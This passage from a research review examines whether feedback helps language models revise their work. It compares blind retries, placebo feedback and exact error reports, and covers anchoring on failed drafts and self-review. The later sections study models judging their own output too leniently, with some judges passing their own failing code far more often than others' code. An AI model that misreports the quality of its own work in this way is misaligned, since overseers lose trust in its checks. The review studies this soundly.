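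### What the gains can be credited to

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* did not include blind retries or placebo feedback, so its gains reflect the combined effect of extra attempts, a view of the previous draft and the contents of the program's report.

For exact length, the published numbers still show that extra attempts can't explain the largest gains. GPT-5.6 Sol's first draft passed 5.2% of the time. If it had written nine independent drafts with that average success rate, the share of tasks with at least one valid draft would have been no more than

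$$1 - (1-0.052)^9 \approx 38\%.$$

It reached 99.6%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4%, well above the 27% ceiling given by the same calculation. Both models must have used something in the conversation. But a capable model might also find some of its own mistakes by rereading the draft, so these results don't measure how much the exact report added.

For some weaker models, retrying without feedback might have worked just as well. Qwen3 14B rose from 2.3% to 15.6%, but nine independent drafts at its starting rate could have reached 19%. This calculation also provides little evidence about whether feedback helped on lexical and compositional tasks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed 71.9% of the lexical tasks, and nine independent drafts at that rate could reach almost 100%.

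In work on formal proofs, the measured benefit of feedback can depend on the comparison used. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), feedback from a proof checker raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Claude Opus. The baseline was a single response, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) made a stricter comparison by giving models either the correct error messages or shuffled ones. With four attempts, they solved 22.5% of the problems with correct messages and 20.8% with shuffled ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to +5.6 points, so the correct messages may not have helped.

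### The same draft with different revisers

A model could also finish with a higher score because its first drafts were better. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same first draft for each of 240 exact-length tasks.

| Who wrote the draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised it | Success when another model revised it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 17.1% (Qwen3 14B) |
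| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 33.8% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 12.9% (GLM-4 9B) |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% (Qwen3 14B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% (GLM-4 9B) |

Llama's advantage was between 42.5 and 77.1 points, so better starting drafts can't explain it. Llama also did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, although differences of that size could be due to chance.

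### Requested and actual changes in length

To see how models respond to a single request, the researchers took fixed texts and varied the target length and the matching feedback, asking for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. If a model followed every request exactly, a graph of actual against requested changes would be a line on which the two are equal.

Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so only 47.4% of the time, and its word count didn't change in 49.8% of cases. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words and tended to add too few.

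Training a model to follow instructions changed these patterns differently in the two model families. Before that training, Llama 3.1 8B moved in the right direction 30.7% of the time. Qwen3 8B improved much less, from 39.1% to 47.4%. The share of its edits that made the error larger fell from 47.3% to 14.2%, but the share that left the length unchanged rose from 35.9% to 49.8%.

The loop can fail even when a model's typical response to a single request is good. Gemma 2 9B's median changes were fairly close to the requested ones in both directions, yet it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. Being off by one or two words still fails the task, though the error looks small on the graph, and each edit must also keep the required words.

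The curves also predicted the results of the full loops fairly poorly. A model's own curve missed the actual change in length by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a curve shared by all models. But for six of the nine models, assuming no change in length gave better predictions.

### Returning to earlier drafts

In most failed trajectories, the model repeated an entire earlier draft character for character. This happened in 84.8% of failures on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. In each family, about half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row. In others, the model alternated between a few versions.

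The 12 local models always picked the most probable next word, which may have encouraged this because there was no randomness to break a pattern. However, their prompts did change each round as the conversation grew longer.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that models that repeated their drafts were less likely to succeed in later revisions. They looked at exact-length tasks that were still unsolved after four revisions and adjusted for factors such as the remaining error. A model whose drafts had all been repeats had about a twentieth of the estimated odds of later success of a model that had never repeated itself. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since an inability to make the edit may cause both.

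More rounds rarely fixed such loops. The researchers continued 144 failed trajectories for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 filled the model's context window.

They then tested whether the conversation history was causing models to repeat their drafts. At points where a model had just repeated a draft, they deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. This raised the chance that the model would write something new at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 cases for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. An exact test gave p = 0.064 for Llama's gain, so even that could be due to chance.

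Seeing the failed text may hold a model back too, but this experiment couldn't test that, because both arms kept the current draft.

Deleting the history had mixed effects on three other models in lexical and compositional tasks, changing the chance of writing something new by anywhere from −61 to +36 points. Part of the reason is that if a model's first revision copies its first draft, deleting the history recreates the exact prompt that led to the copy. This happened 209 times, and the model wrote the same text again in 199 of those cases. Excluding these cases changed the effect for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks from −32 to +13 points. Final success still changed little in most comparisons.

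### IFEval and what its programs measure

Length limits in IFEval, the set of 541 checkable prompts, are typically ranges such as "at least 50 words", which are much easier to satisfy than the exact counts in these exact-length tasks.

Each prompt in the test by Zhou and colleagues contains one to three instructions, drawn from 25 types that cover features such as length, format, capital letters and keywords. A newer and harder test, IFBench, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

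IFEval's whole-prompt score, like joint success, can fail to reflect progress. If a model fixes two of three violations, its score for individual instructions rises, but its whole-prompt score stays at zero.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, extended IFEval to up to ten instructions per prompt. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the individual instructions when a prompt had two and 66% when it had ten. Part of this drop may come from instructions that are hard to combine, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating a word.

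### Detailed reports and pass/fail reports

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detail helps by comparing full reports with bare pass/fail verdicts, using a verifier called NSVIF.

NSVIF has a language model break an instruction into separate constraints. The model writes a Python program to check whether the answer meets constraints such as length or keywords, but judges tone and topic directly. A logic solver then combines the results.

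This makes NSVIF much more accurate than a plain model judge, though not an exact verifier. On a benchmark with 429 invalid answers and 391 valid ones, NSVIF with GPT-4.1 accepted 23 of the invalid answers and rejected 18 of the valid ones. GPT-4.1 as a plain judge accepted 347 of the invalid answers, or 81%, and rejected 2 valid ones. In the 23 cases where NSVIF accepted an invalid answer, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version met the constraints.

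Su and colleagues tested feedback on nine writing instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. With NSVIF's detailed reports, GPT-4.1 produced an accepted answer for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When told only that its answer had failed, it succeeded on five in fewer than three rounds and on a sixth in 11 rounds, but did not succeed on the remaining three within the limit of 15.

The result favours detailed reports, but nine instructions is a very small sample. Three were solved only with detailed reports and none only with the other type, which gives p = 0.25 on McNemar's test. Five of the nine needed fewer than three rounds with either type, so the details may have made no difference for those.

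Elder and colleagues had a model judge identify violated instructions and then asked Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite its answer. Rewriting improved the answers slightly less when the feedback also explained the violations. This doesn't contradict the result from NSVIF, because the judge was right only 73% of the time and some of the explanations were presumably wrong.

The judge's errors also limited another method, in which the model wrote five revisions and the judge picked the best. With ten instructions, this raised the share of instructions followed from 66% to 70%. When IFEval's own programs picked the revision instead, the share rose to about 75%.

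*Seq@K* (2026) is a better test of when details matter because it includes independent retries. On tasks graded with a rubric, pass/fail feedback led to about as many repairs as retrying. Critiques from a model that couldn't see the rubric did no better, but critiques based on the rubric led to many more repairs. In coding, pass/fail feedback changed two models' scores by at most 3.3 points compared with five independent attempts, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores by 17 to 26 points.

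*Seq@K* attributes Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why its code failed. If this is right, a detailed report helps most when it contains something the model couldn't have found on its own. For a weak model, a word count is a good example, since models often estimate lengths instead of counting. This may be why naming the first faulty step helped GPT-4 so much in Blocksworld, where it was poor at finding such steps itself.

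### Results round by round

Two larger benchmarks track how much each round of detailed feedback adds. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meeseeks, a set of over 700 mostly multi-part writing requests in Chinese. One example is a request for 32 informal and 40 formal comments on a video, each seven words long. After a failed answer, the model receives a list of the unmet requirements with explanations and tries again, for three answers in total. A language model helps check the answers, and human reviewers found the whole process 98.4% accurate.

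*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduced MultiCodeIF, a benchmark of 2,021 programming tasks in 14 languages. Their constraints range from naming rules to the choice of algorithm. When a model fails, it receives its previous code and the constraint it violated, for up to four rounds.

| All constraints met (%) | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
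|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeseeks: o3-mini (high) | 58.3 | 73.4 | 78.1 | – | – |
| Meeseeks: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 48.2 | 61.3 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Meeseeks: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9 | 57.3 | 66.1 | – | – |
| Meeseeks: DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6 | 48.5 | 54.7 | – | – |
| Meeseeks: GPT-4o | 31.2 | 45.3 | 53.1 | – | – |
| Meeseeks: GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 35.2 | 39.5 | – | – |
| MultiCodeIF: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
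| MultiCodeIF: GPT-4o | 62.1 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

The results in *Ask, Fail, Repeat* show gains of between 13 and 30 points on Meeseeks over the two rounds, although the paper's text says that most models improved by over 50 points. Word-count requirements remained among the hardest. Even after the last round, GPT-4o-mini met only 48.9% of them and o3-mini met 81.3%.

Wang and colleagues also note that feedback reduces the advantage of reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 12.3 points from reasoning on the first answer, but only 3.6 points after two rounds. They suggest that the feedback and earlier answers partly replace the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that reasoning had already prevented many of the easy mistakes, so the remaining ones were harder to fix with feedback.

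Neither benchmark compared these gains with blind retries. MultiCodeIF also relies on GPT-4-Turbo to judge constraints such as code quality and choice of algorithm. GPT-4-Turbo may therefore have accepted some later repairs that did not meet the constraints.

The MultiCodeIF feedback may also have contained less information than it seems. The two models' starting scores match their scores on the benchmark's 1,526 single-constraint tasks, which suggests that the repair experiment used those tasks. If so, the feedback repeated the one constraint already in the prompt and added only that the code had failed, not where or why. The gains of about 16 to 20 points would then be evidence about pass/fail feedback.

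## Placebo feedback and blind retries

Experiments that compare revised answers only with first answers, as the Meeseeks and MultiCodeIF benchmarks did, cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. Suppose each new attempt at a failed task has a 10% chance of success. Eight attempts without feedback would solve $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, of the failed tasks. A feedback loop that solved 40% of them in eight rounds would appear to help, even though the model would have solved more without feedback.

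### Four ways to retry a coding task

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much of the gain from feedback remains after subtracting the value of extra attempts. The tasks were the 378 short Python problems in MBPP+, and the models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts and stopped at the first one that passed. Verma compared four kinds of retry, all starting from the same failed programs:

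- Blind retry: the model received only the original prompt.
- Placebo: it also saw the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- Test feedback: it saw the failed program, a failing input, the expected result and the actual result.
- Reflection: it saw the same test feedback and had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

| Tasks solved (%) | First attempt | Blind retry | Placebo | Test feedback | Reflection |
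|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B model | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B model | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Compared with the first attempt, test feedback seems to add 12.2 points for the 1.5B model. But blind retries added 18.3. The differences between the conditions show what the 12.2 points consist of:

$$12.2 = \underbrace{18.3}_{\text{more attempts}} - \underbrace{6.1}_{\text{seeing the failed program}} + \underbrace{0.0}_{\text{test results}}$$

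The 1.5B model failed 164 tasks at first, then solved 69 of them with blind retries, 46 with the placebo and 46 with real test feedback. The 6.1-point loss is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). Seeing its failed program lowered the 3B model's score by 6.9 points. Adding the test results recovered 2.6 points, which could be chance. For the 7B model, the four conditions were too close to tell apart.

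These retries are blind only for the model, because the tests decide when to stop in every condition. The experiment therefore shows that knowing when a program works is very valuable, but telling a small model why its last program failed adds little. Stechly and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with graph colouring.

Blind retries also used the fewest tokens. The 1.5B model wrote about 63,000 with blind retries, 129,000 with test feedback and 345,000 with reflection.

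### Anchoring on a failed program

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying a different approach. To measure this, Verma scored how similar each attempt's code was to the previous attempt's. When models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. An exact copy fails the same tests, so if half of the eight retries are copies, the model tries only four new programs.

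Jiang and colleagues observed repeated drafts under exact feedback, which could partly have come from the model always picking the most probable next word. That can't explain Verma's result, because Verma's retries included randomness. Reflection reduced the share of near-identical retries by about a third, and it did at least as well as the placebo and test feedback at every model size.

A long prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. To test this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change. This is only limited evidence against distraction, because the examples did lower the 1.5B model's score by 2.4 points, and they affected a single attempt at every task, whereas the failed programs affected up to eight retries at the tasks the model had failed.

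*Try Again, Don't Look Back* also reports the same loss in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, and in the 1.5B Qwen model run without the compression Verma had used to fit the models on a small graphics card.

| | Solved at first attempt | Loss from placebo compared with blind retry | Loss as a share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18% |
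| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 7% |

The loss shrinks as first attempts improve, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a stronger model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one, so staying near it does less harm. But some of the correlation arises because a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer on which to lose anything. As a share of failed tasks, the loss is about the same for the four weakest set-ups and falls only for the two largest models. That still fits Verma's explanation, but only those two models provide evidence for it.

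*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem: small models that call software tools often repeat a call they have just seen fail. It reports that most of this tendency remained when the prompt showed someone else's failed call. That call shared most of its text with the model's own, so the models may copy similar text regardless of who wrote it.

Larger models also anchor on their earlier reasoning. *AhaPro* (2026) tested Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max on picture puzzles. Removing a model's earlier reasoning reduced how often it kept a wrong answer, by 31.7 points for Plus and 38.6 points for Max. However, the models found the right answer only slightly more often and made more mistakes on puzzles they had previously got right.

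It may be better to discard only part of a failed attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions to competition maths problems at ten points and had Qwen3-4B continue from each. In the examples it shows, the model often solved the problem when the cut came early, but its success rate dropped sharply for cuts after a certain point and stayed low.

### Separating the failed code from the test results

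*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) split feedback into more parts and found that its content did matter. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and only hard cases, which were 290 pairings of a model and a coding task in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the basic tests. The model made four attempts in each condition, and a pairing counted as solved only if a program passed both the basic tests and further tests that never appeared in a prompt.

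| Added to the original task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
| Request for a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Request and failed code | 8 |
| Request, failed code and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Request, failed code and test facts | 26 |
| Test facts only | 15 |

The test facts were up to six tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and correct outputs. The placebo had the same layout and number of bullet points but contained only general statements about requirements.

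Code with test facts solved 22 pairings that the placebo didn't and missed 7 that the placebo solved, a net gain of 15 (p = 0.004). It had no net gain over blind retry, as each condition solved 20 pairings that the other didn't. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about ±4.4 percentage points.

These results are compatible because the placebo condition includes the failed code, which appears to hurt performance. Test facts offset that harm, but the models could have avoided it by starting again. Comparing feedback only with the placebo would have suggested that feedback helps, without revealing that starting again without feedback works just as well.

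The models solved 23 pairings when the prompt requested a corrected solution without including the failed code, and only 8 when it included both. The harm therefore came from the code itself or the extra length, not the request. Prompts with the failed code were almost three times as long.

The net gain of 15 over the placebo may not be reliable. On 60 other pairings, code with facts solved two fewer than the placebo did. İşcan later made fresh attempts on 69 near misses, in which the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the basic tests. Code with facts solved only one more of these than the placebo did.

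It also solved six more of these near misses than blind retry did, though this could be chance (p = 0.073). If the difference is real, it is mostly due to the nearly correct code, since the placebo did almost as well without any facts. In the main experiment, blind retry had done better on pairings where the earlier programs had passed no tests. This fits Verma's view that the harm from keeping a failed program depends on how bad the program is.

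### How far the two studies disagree

In Verma's experiment, test results added 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over a placebo, depending on model size, and none of these gains was significant. İşcan found a significant gain of 5.2 points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.8). Verma's figures are shares of all tasks, while İşcan's are shares of cases the models had already failed. As shares of the failed tasks, Verma's gains are 0%, about 7% and about 3%, and only the 0% gain, for the 1.5B model, falls outside İşcan's interval.

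The remaining difference could come from the studies' designs. İşcan chose harder tasks, showed up to six failed tests, and gave the model its best program so far instead of its latest one. Any of these choices could make test results more useful, but neither study varied them. Given the weak follow-up results, test results most likely help such small models slightly, and by less than the estimated 5.2 points.

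### Error reports from the wrong task

A report can also help by steering the model in a general way, without giving useful information about the particular error. Experimenters can test for this with mismatched feedback, which is a real report taken from a different failure.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tried this in July on 40 difficult coding tasks with a 1.5B model. A program called a controller learned from errors as it went and used them to write repair prompts. With four attempts per task, the model solved:

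- 12 tasks with a placebo that kept the layout but removed the error content;
- 10 with real error reports;
- 8 with reports from other tasks;
- 7 with real reports from a controller that had stopped learning.

İşcan also tested whether models benefit more if they learn from error reports in training. İşcan trained one add-on to the model's weights on 1,964 real examples of failed code and its errors, and another on the same examples with the error reports shuffled between tasks. The model solved 8 tasks with the add-on trained on real reports, 10 with the one trained on shuffled reports, and 8 with no add-on.

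Neither result shows that error content helps, but the study was too small to rule it out. In each planned comparison, outcomes differed on at most eight tasks. Even with eight, results would have had to be better with real reports on at least seven to make chance an unlikely explanation. The study also used only the basic tests, and its prompt experiment did not include a plain blind retry.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) is a larger study and gives clearer evidence. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After each failure, a fixed rule identified the type of error and selected a short instruction, such as not to open the gripper after lifting. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. It had five retries for each of 252 failures.

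| Retry condition | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Instruction matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Instruction for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed instruction per task | 86.1% |
| Blind retry | 68.3% |
| Matched instruction, editing the old program | 21.4% |

The instructions added about 17 points over blind retry, but those that matched the failure did not work detectably better than those that didn't. They seem to have worked as general advice about the task. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, adding the fixed instruction and a slightly different request to the initial prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. Some apparent learning from feedback may therefore come from a better prompt. Similarly, Self-Refine's advantage disappeared once the first prompt clearly stated the requirements.

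General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One task required the robot to hold a nut by its rim, but the advice was to grasp the centre. The model recovered 82.5% of failures with this advice and 97.5% with blind retries.

Aphale and Singh also show that a placebo can be misleading. In an earlier version of their experiment, generic text of the same length as the real instructions recovered 29.8 points fewer failures than blind retry. The prompt told the model to follow a repair plan, but the generic text didn't contain one, which may have confused the model. Almost any feedback would look good next to such a placebo, so experiments need blind retries as well.

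### Giving every condition the same budget

Unequal numbers of attempts can create an apparent gain where there is none. İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* gives an example from the study's own earlier results. After each attempt, a program chose which of three ways of generating code to try next. It seemed to beat the best single way by 6.0 points (p = 0.014), but it had made 12 attempts per task and the single way only 8. With 8 attempts each, the advantage was 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). A version that chose at random had also done about as well as the program when given 12 attempts.

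Conditions with the same number of attempts can use different amounts of text. In İşcan's June study, prompts with code and test facts averaged 1,483 characters, compared with 406 for blind retry. With the same total amount of text, blind retry could have made more attempts and might have performed better. Aphale and Singh compared conditions under the same token limit, counting both prompts and answers. Their matched instructions kept an advantage of about 15 points over blind retry, so short, relevant guidance can be a better use of tokens than more blind retries.

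### No placebo tests on facts or text constraints

No one seems to have published a placebo-controlled test of feedback on factual questions or on text constraints such as word limits, though a few studies come close.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, logic and judging whether statements about sports were plausible. The models saw the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, wrote themselves hints that didn't give the answers away, and tried again. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. Telling the models only that their previous answer was wrong raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points, though across fewer combinations of model and dataset.

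Telling the model that its answer is wrong reveals the correct answer to the sports questions, which have only two options, so this feedback is not a true placebo. A blind retry would have separated the value of this information from the value of another attempt.

*Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (2025) found that, on reasoning problems, using a negative verdict only to trigger a new attempt gave better accuracy than also putting the verdict in the prompt.

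The closest tests on written text have other goals or controls. *iFlip* (2026) includes a random-feedback condition, but the task is to edit a text so that its label changes, for example from a positive review to a negative one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares second revisions made with and without a user's feedback, but only for requests where feedback had already worked and revising without it had failed, so the comparison favours feedback.

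The coding results may not apply to factual questions. Blind retry works well in coding because new attempts often differ and tests can identify a correct one. A model with a factual misconception will probably repeat it, and no test would identify an occasional right answer. A report that supplies the correct fact should therefore help much more than another attempt.

Exact word limits also differ from these coding tasks because a blind retry discards a draft that may be only a few words off. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at meeting these limits by revising its drafts than it could have by writing independent ones.

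The evidence against feedback also comes mostly from models with at most 7 billion parameters writing short programs, so the conclusion may not apply to larger models. When Aphale and Singh tried a 32B model on cube stacking, blind retries and matched instructions each recovered the same 52 of 55 failures, which left almost no room for a difference. Blind retry is also not the best choice for every model. In *Seq@K*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made large gains from pass/fail feedback.

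Retrying is also unusually easy in these experiments. A short program takes little time to write and test, and Aphale and Singh reset the simulated scene before every attempt. A real robot that has dropped an object, or an agent that has sent the wrong email, can't start again from the same point.

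## The author, a fresh reader and an outside measurement as reviewers

An agent that can't undo a failed attempt needs a check before its work counts as finished. The simplest option is to have the model review its own work, but a common objection is that models judge their own work too leniently.

### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist good corrections to their own writing. They collected IFEval answers that broke at least one instruction and generated small edits for each, such as inserting a missing keyword or removing commas. They then used IFEval's own program to select an edit that fixed a broken instruction without breaking another. They left out minimum word counts because no small edit can fix them.

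A model then accepted or rejected the edit. The author decided in the same conversation in which it had written the draft. A fresh reader, which was always a different model, saw the task, the draft and the edit in a new conversation. Neither knew that a program had approved the edit. The measure is the gap between their rejection rates:

$$G = r_{\text{author}} - r_{\text{fresh}}$$

A positive gap means that authors turn down more good corrections than outsiders do.

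The first of three pilots had no real authors. Models were only told that a draft was their own or another model's, and they accepted 44.3% of the good edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of those to drafts labelled as another model's. Acceptance was low because each draft came with several similar edits, which the models often rejected as redundant. The second pilot used real authors and one edit per draft. On 27 drafts, authors and fresh readers both accepted 84.0% of the edits, with a margin of error of ±13.6 points on the difference. The third pilot covered 85 drafts by four models.

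| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh reader | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

The 95% interval for the overall gap runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points, so there is no sign that authors defended their drafts. But the authors' rejection rates were all close to 15%, while the fresh readers' ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. The gaps therefore mostly reflect how strict the fresh readers were. Llama's gap of −28.2 points, for example, comes from strict readers rather than an unusually tolerant author. Guey and Bougault acknowledge this flaw and suggest having all the other models judge each draft. Having the author's own model judge it in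 a new conversation would be a more direct test.

In 38 of 39 cases where an author rejected a good edit, it objected to a flaw in the edit, such as an inserted name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other case, it simply preferred the original. This is weak evidence that authors judge edits fairly, because the study didn't classify the fresh readers' reasons, and a model biased toward its own draft could still name a flaw.

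### The same model in a new conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own work both in the original conversation and in a new one, so the author and the fresh reader were the same model. The models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The software's tests showed which patches worked.

In a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. A failing patch got a better rating than a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and about 8% to 11% of the time in the same conversation, mainly because the model rated failing patches higher there. Simply telling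 a model that it had written the patch had little effect, which fits Guey and Bougault's first pilot.

These results are compatible with the IFEval study finding no gap, because judging a supplied fix is easier than finding an error. An edit that adds a keyword shows the model where to look, so it only has to check whether the task requires that keyword. A model rating a patch gets no such hint. The IFEval study skipped the step of noticing the error, which the detection rate $d$ represents in the net-gain formula. A model could accept nearly every good correction and still find few errors itself. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this may not be the whole explanation.

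### What the blind spot measures

*Self-Correction Bench*, the source of the planted "1 + 1 = 3" example, gives the best-known figure for how badly models miss their own errors. It places the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

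If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. *Self-Correction Bench* reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

The test never asks the model to check anything, so 64.5% isn't the share of errors that models miss when they review their work. The model can end its reply after an error in its own turn, but it has to respond when the error is in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and a request to review the answer might have a similar effect.

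The errors are also planted. When models were shown errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but that were presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. *Self-Correction Bench* treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knows enough to catch, since a model may miss the rest because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use it. Models may also have caught some errors because they had a second attempt, not because the speaker changed. So for most of a model's real errors, there is no evidence that a change of speaker would help.

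Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on two of the three question sets when the error was in its own turn. A likely reason is that examples used to train ordinary chat models rarely contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the reasoning examples in two large collections typically contain dozens. But Khullar and colleagues found that more room to reason did not consistently make models less lenient towards their own work, so reasoning may help a model recover from an error without making it judge its own work impartially.

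### Looking for errors in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song tested whether a new session helps a model find errors in finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error.

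| What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| New session, request and finished work | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Same session, first review | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper reported that review in a new session beat all the alternatives, but Song has since withdrawn most of that claim. One run of ordinary same-session review had to be excluded because the records might not contain the model's unedited output. Without that run, review in a new session is not reliably better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26).

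Song still considers the new session's advantage over a second review in the same session robust (p = 0.004), but nearly all of it comes from the first run. The difference was 18.5 points in that run, 2.5 in the second and −0.2 in the third. The reviews in the new session were also in English and the others in Korean, which could have affected both their quality and the automatic matching with the planted errors.

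Reviewers found no more than about 28% of the planted errors on average in any condition. If the conversation history were the usual obstacle, removing it should have helped more.

To check constraints, a reviewer in a new session also needs the original request, because constraints such as a word limit don't appear in the finished text. Song's reviewers did somewhat worse when they had the request (p = 0.057), but most of that difference also comes from the first run.

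### Judges that repeat the author's mistakes

A model that reviews its own answer in a new conversation can't see the history, but it still has the same misunderstandings. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could also check. Looking only at requirements that the answers had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

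Pombal and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 judges were more lenient on average towards their own failures on IFEval, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tests, most judges clearly favoured their own code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as an unrelated model's. But that ratio compares small error rates, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right.

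Pombal and colleagues call this self-preference, but correlated errors could produce the same pattern. A model that misreads a programming problem will probably judge its code by the same misreading. This would also explain why the effect was weaker on IFEval, where an instruction such as "no commas" is hard to misread. If so, hiding who wrote the answer will not help much.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a company's test of its own spreadsheet agent on 400 tasks. Checking rescued six tasks when a small model trained for the job did it, but only two when the model that had done the work checked itself. These numbers are too small to show much, and the checker's training may matter more than its independence.

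### Results that aren't visible in the work

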